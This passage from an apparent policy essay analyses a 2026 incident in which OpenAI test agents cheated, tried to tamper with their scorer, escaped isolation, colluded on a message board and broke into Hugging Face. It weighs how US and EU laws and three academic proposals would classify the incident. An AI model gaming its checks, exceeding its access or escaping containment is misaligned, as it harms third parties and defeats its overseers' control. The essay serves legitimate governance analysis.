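OpenAI's first account supports the second explanation. In July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The tests were also unusually hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that rarely gives up may well look elsewhere for the answer to a task it cannot complete legitimately.

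But the August account also contains evidence of other goals. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating. They continued because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it, although OpenAI's version did not. Greenblatt found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Getting the scorer to accept an answer is a different goal from the assigned one, which was to exploit a particular program. The agents probably learned this other goal in training, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating.

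Some agents went further and stopped working on their own tasks. They sought access and information useful to the group. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

A tester could partly separate these explanations by telling the agents, truthfully, that the scorer would accept the answer alone. An agent whose only goal was to pass would submit its answer and stop. One that had adopted the group's aims might carry on, and one that was pursuing the assigned goal would return to the program it was supposed to exploit. On the existing evidence, "an assigned goal by forbidden means" fairly describes what many agents did at first, but it does not explain why so many continued after they had the answer.

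### Which clauses apply to the incident

| Text | Assigned goal by forbidden means | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Breaking instructions or rules; operating beyond the intended scope | Pursuing goals that designers or operators did not intend |
| SB 53 | Reportable only if the clause on deception applies | The same |
| EU code of practice | Lawlessness; harmful use of capabilities | Misalignment with human intent; perhaps "goal-pursuing" |
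| Sanders–Casar summary | No clause on incidents | The same |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) and EU Article 3(1) | No clause on incidents | The same |

S. 2938 covers both explanations because its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes rule-breaking and unintended goals as separate items. An official could therefore classify the incident without knowing what goals the agents were pursuing. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the incident, because it sets up a testing programme, not an incident-reporting system. No federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the policy institute IAPS.

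The EU's code would also let an assessor record the behaviour under either explanation. It lists collusion between AI systems, which fits the message board well. The Sanders–Casar summary defines superintelligence by capability, so under that definition the incident is only evidence of what the agents could do.

California's law is the hardest to apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considers the law's four types of critical safety incident, which it says New York and Illinois define identically. Three require injury or catastrophic harm, which the attack did not cause. Only the fourth, on deceiving the developer, could apply, and it has conditions about testing and catastrophic risk.

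Arnold and Llerena say it is arguable that the models deceived OpenAI, but point out that the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. They think the testing condition is arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk seems hardest to establish, in their view, because the incident fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

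They wrote in July, before the detailed findings appeared. Greenblatt has since reported that agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Whether this counts as deception against the developer depends on whether fooling an automatic scorer counts as fooling the company that runs it. A court could reasonably say that it does, since an employee who fools the company's expenses software has deceived the company. But the clause also requires an attempt to subvert "controls or monitoring", and a test scorer is not clearly either. The agents did defeat a control when they escaped from isolation, but using a software flaw to escape is not necessarily deceptive.

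An agent's ultimate goal matters less under this clause, which does not require subversion to be the final aim. An agent can act "to subvert" monitoring whether it deceives its developer to finish an assigned task or to pursue a goal of its own.

California's emergency services office concluded that no report was necessary. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The hearing took place more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says no report was required partly because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. The state's attorney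 general has announced his own investigation.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024.

In the EU, the dispute concerns which stages of development the AI Act covers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, the Act exempts research,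 and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from tests at all.

The exemption is a better defence for an unreleased model than for one already on the market. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. A company could hardly argue that a commercial model stops being a general-purpose AI model whenever the company's own staff test it. The agents' ultimate goals would not affect whether the company had properly assessed that model's risks.

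### Three proposals based on goal pursuit

Some researchers want the law to treat the pursuit of goals as a danger in itself, at least in very capable systems. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the most direct proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to be more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

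Cohen and colleagues begin their argument with reinforcement learning. An agent that tries to maximise its reward over a long period has a reason to stop people from interfering with the reward, and therefore to deceive them or escape their control if it gets the opportunity. They extend this argument to long-term planning agents in general, since people can interfere with almost any long-term goal. The goal does not have to be harmful, and a person may have assigned it.

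They do not think tests would solve the problem. An agent capable enough to recognise a test could behave well until it was over. Testers could offer the agent a real opportunity to take control, but if the agent took it, the test would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The July incident illustrates this trade-off. OpenAI learned a great deal about its agents' tendencies, partly because its containment failed, and another company bore some of the consequences.

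Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, bases his proposal on three properties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the most dangerous form of AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, meaning independence of action; high generality, meaning broad scope and adaptability; and high intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. He proposes requirements that become stricter as these properties accumulate:

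| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, including proof of controllability |
| 4 | Also above $10^{27}$ FLOPs in training, or $10^{20}$ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

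The ban in tier 4 would last until countries agreed to lift the limits on computation. Aguirre counts the computation a system uses while it runs, which SB 53 and S. 2938 do not. But the 10,000 copies of the shop agent would use about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, less than a five-hundredth of Aguirre's limit.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI", that would keep the intelligence and have as little as possible of the other two. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would be trained to explain the world, not to act in it or to imitate or please people.

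Lawmakers could turn this into a legal test by giving lighter duties to developers who show that a system is non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high. Some kind of supervisor would have helped in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face during tests. OpenAI found that its existing monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been running it on those tests.

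The three proposals classify the earlier cases as follows.

| Case | Cohen and colleagues: a long-term planning agent? | Aguirre: which tier? | Bengio and colleagues: agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer | No | 0 or 1 | No |
| Question-answerer | Probably not | 2 | Depends on its training |
| Shop agent | Yes, but perhaps not capable enough for the ban | 2 | Yes |
| Purchasing agents | Both, if they plan far enough ahead | Same tier, probably 3 | Both |
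| OpenAI's agents in July | Probably | 3 or 4 | Yes |

The credit scorer estimates a probability and does not plan. It might outperform every loan officer at that one task, but it is not obvious whether such narrow skill counts as high intelligence under Aguirre's tiers. The consequences are small either way, because tier 1 adds duties only where the risk and use warrant them.

Whether the question-answerer has a goal depends largely on how the developer trained it. A model trained only to predict text is close to what Bengio and colleagues want. If the developer then rewarded answers that users liked, the model may have learned to please people, which is a goal even for a system without tools. The better reading is that the model chooses among plans to achieve a goal only when a user asks it to. A strict regulator might still say that its developer designed it to produce plans, because it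 can write a ten-year business plan on request.

The shop agent is the clearest example of a system that these definitions newly cover. Aguirre would require registration and an audit for it because it is general and autonomous, however little computation its developer used. Cohen and colleagues' definition also covers it, but they propose to control the most capable agents partly through the resources needed to build them. A regulator who measured those resources only by training computation would again miss the shop agent.

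All three proposals treat the careful purchasing agent and the overreaching one the same way. Cohen and colleagues would not see this as a mistake, because they expect a capable agent to have the same incentive to escape control regardless of how it behaved in tests. Under Aguirre's tiers, the difference between the two agents would appear later, when the developer of the overreaching agent tried to prove that people could control it.

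### Objections and replies

Regulators cannot easily establish what goal a system is pursuing. If the law applied only to systems with a particular goal, companies and regulators could argue for years about how to interpret an agent's behaviour, as the different accounts of the July incident suggest.

The proposals largely avoid this difficulty because none requires identifying a learned goal. Cohen and colleagues ask what an algorithm is *designed* to do, which a regulator can investigate through training records. If a developer rewarded an agent for a shop's profit over six months, the agent was designed to plan for at least that long. Aguirre asks how independently a system can act, which testers can measure. A rule based on the ideas of Bengio and colleagues would require the developer to show that its system was not an agent.

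This is a good reply, but a test of design can miss planning that a system learns by accident. OpenAI believes that its agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from training in which some agents were allowed to work together, so the company had not designed the behaviour that made the incident so serious. A test of how independently a system can act would detect more, but it measures a capability and cannot distinguish an agent that exceeds its authority from one that does not.

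The owner of the shop agent could also rename it a "workflow assistant", or split it into a model that suggests the next step and a simple program that carries it out. The new name should not matter, because all three definitions depend on what a system does. Nor should the split, if regulators assess the two parts together. Cohen and colleagues' definition also covers an algorithm that only produces plans.

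Dividing a long planning period into short ones is a more serious problem. Suppose the owner replaces one instruction to maximise profit over six months with a script that prompts the model each morning to improve that day's position. The model now plans one day ahead, about 180 times. If its notes carry over from day to day, the result may be much the same, but the owner can argue that no part of the system plans over a long horizon. Osogami's approach is harder to evade because an inspector could count the actions the system takes without human involvement. The owner might then employ someone to click "approve" 5,000 times a day, so the rule would have to require meaningful review.

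A law that applied to every system with a goal would cover a great deal of harmless software, including ordinary chess programs. A chess program compares sequences of moves and chooses the one most likely to lead to checkmate, so it produces plans and prefers the better ones. If 40 moves count as a long horizon, it fits the definition of a long-term planning agent almost perfectly.

The proponents can answer that none of them would regulate goals alone. Cohen and colleagues would ban only agents that are sufficiently capable, and a chess program is not capable of escaping human control. Under Aguirre's tiers, it is strong in intelligence at most. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, its affordances are limited to moves on the board. This reply succeeds, but it means that goal pursuit cannot be the only trigger for regulation. Each proposal also needs a capability threshold, and capability is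 difficult to measure.

Another objection to the ban on capable long-term planning agents has become stronger since Cohen and colleagues proposed it in 2024. At the time, the ban would mostly have affected future systems. By late 2026, leading companies were selling agents that could complete tasks of a day or more. The ban could cover some of the industry's main products if a day counts as a long horizon, but if only years count, an agent could do a lot of damage within the permitted time. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a ban is most useful before such products become common, but any legislature that adopted one now would have to decide which existing agents to withdraw.

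### Weaknesses of triggers based on capability

A law that ignored goals would avoid these arguments, but thresholds for training computation become less accurate as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about three a year. If that continues, the time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is

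$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take only $10^{25}$ in about two years. It would have the same abilities but fall well below the thresholds in SB 53 and S. 2938. A legislature could lower the threshold every year, but the law would then cover more and more developers, including some whose models were not dangerous.

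Newsom made a related criticism when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a computation threshold.

Direct tests of capability would catch an efficient model, but a threshold based on them would treat a model the same in every setting, even though the conditions in which a company uses it affect its behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise its infrastructure during the hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product.

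Some of these weaknesses matter less if a law uses capability only to determine which companies it covers, and conduct to determine what they must report. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that reveal failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The July incident would have met all three main criteria without anyone first having to determine the agents' goals.

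The word "unexpected" would need some care, since a company could claim afterwards that it had foreseen almost anything. A regulator could ask developers to write down, before each major test, what they expect their models to do and which actions would count as unexpected. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as May, but the company's leaders did not understand the significance until July. A written prediction that the agents would stay isolated and work alone would have made those observations much harder to overlook.
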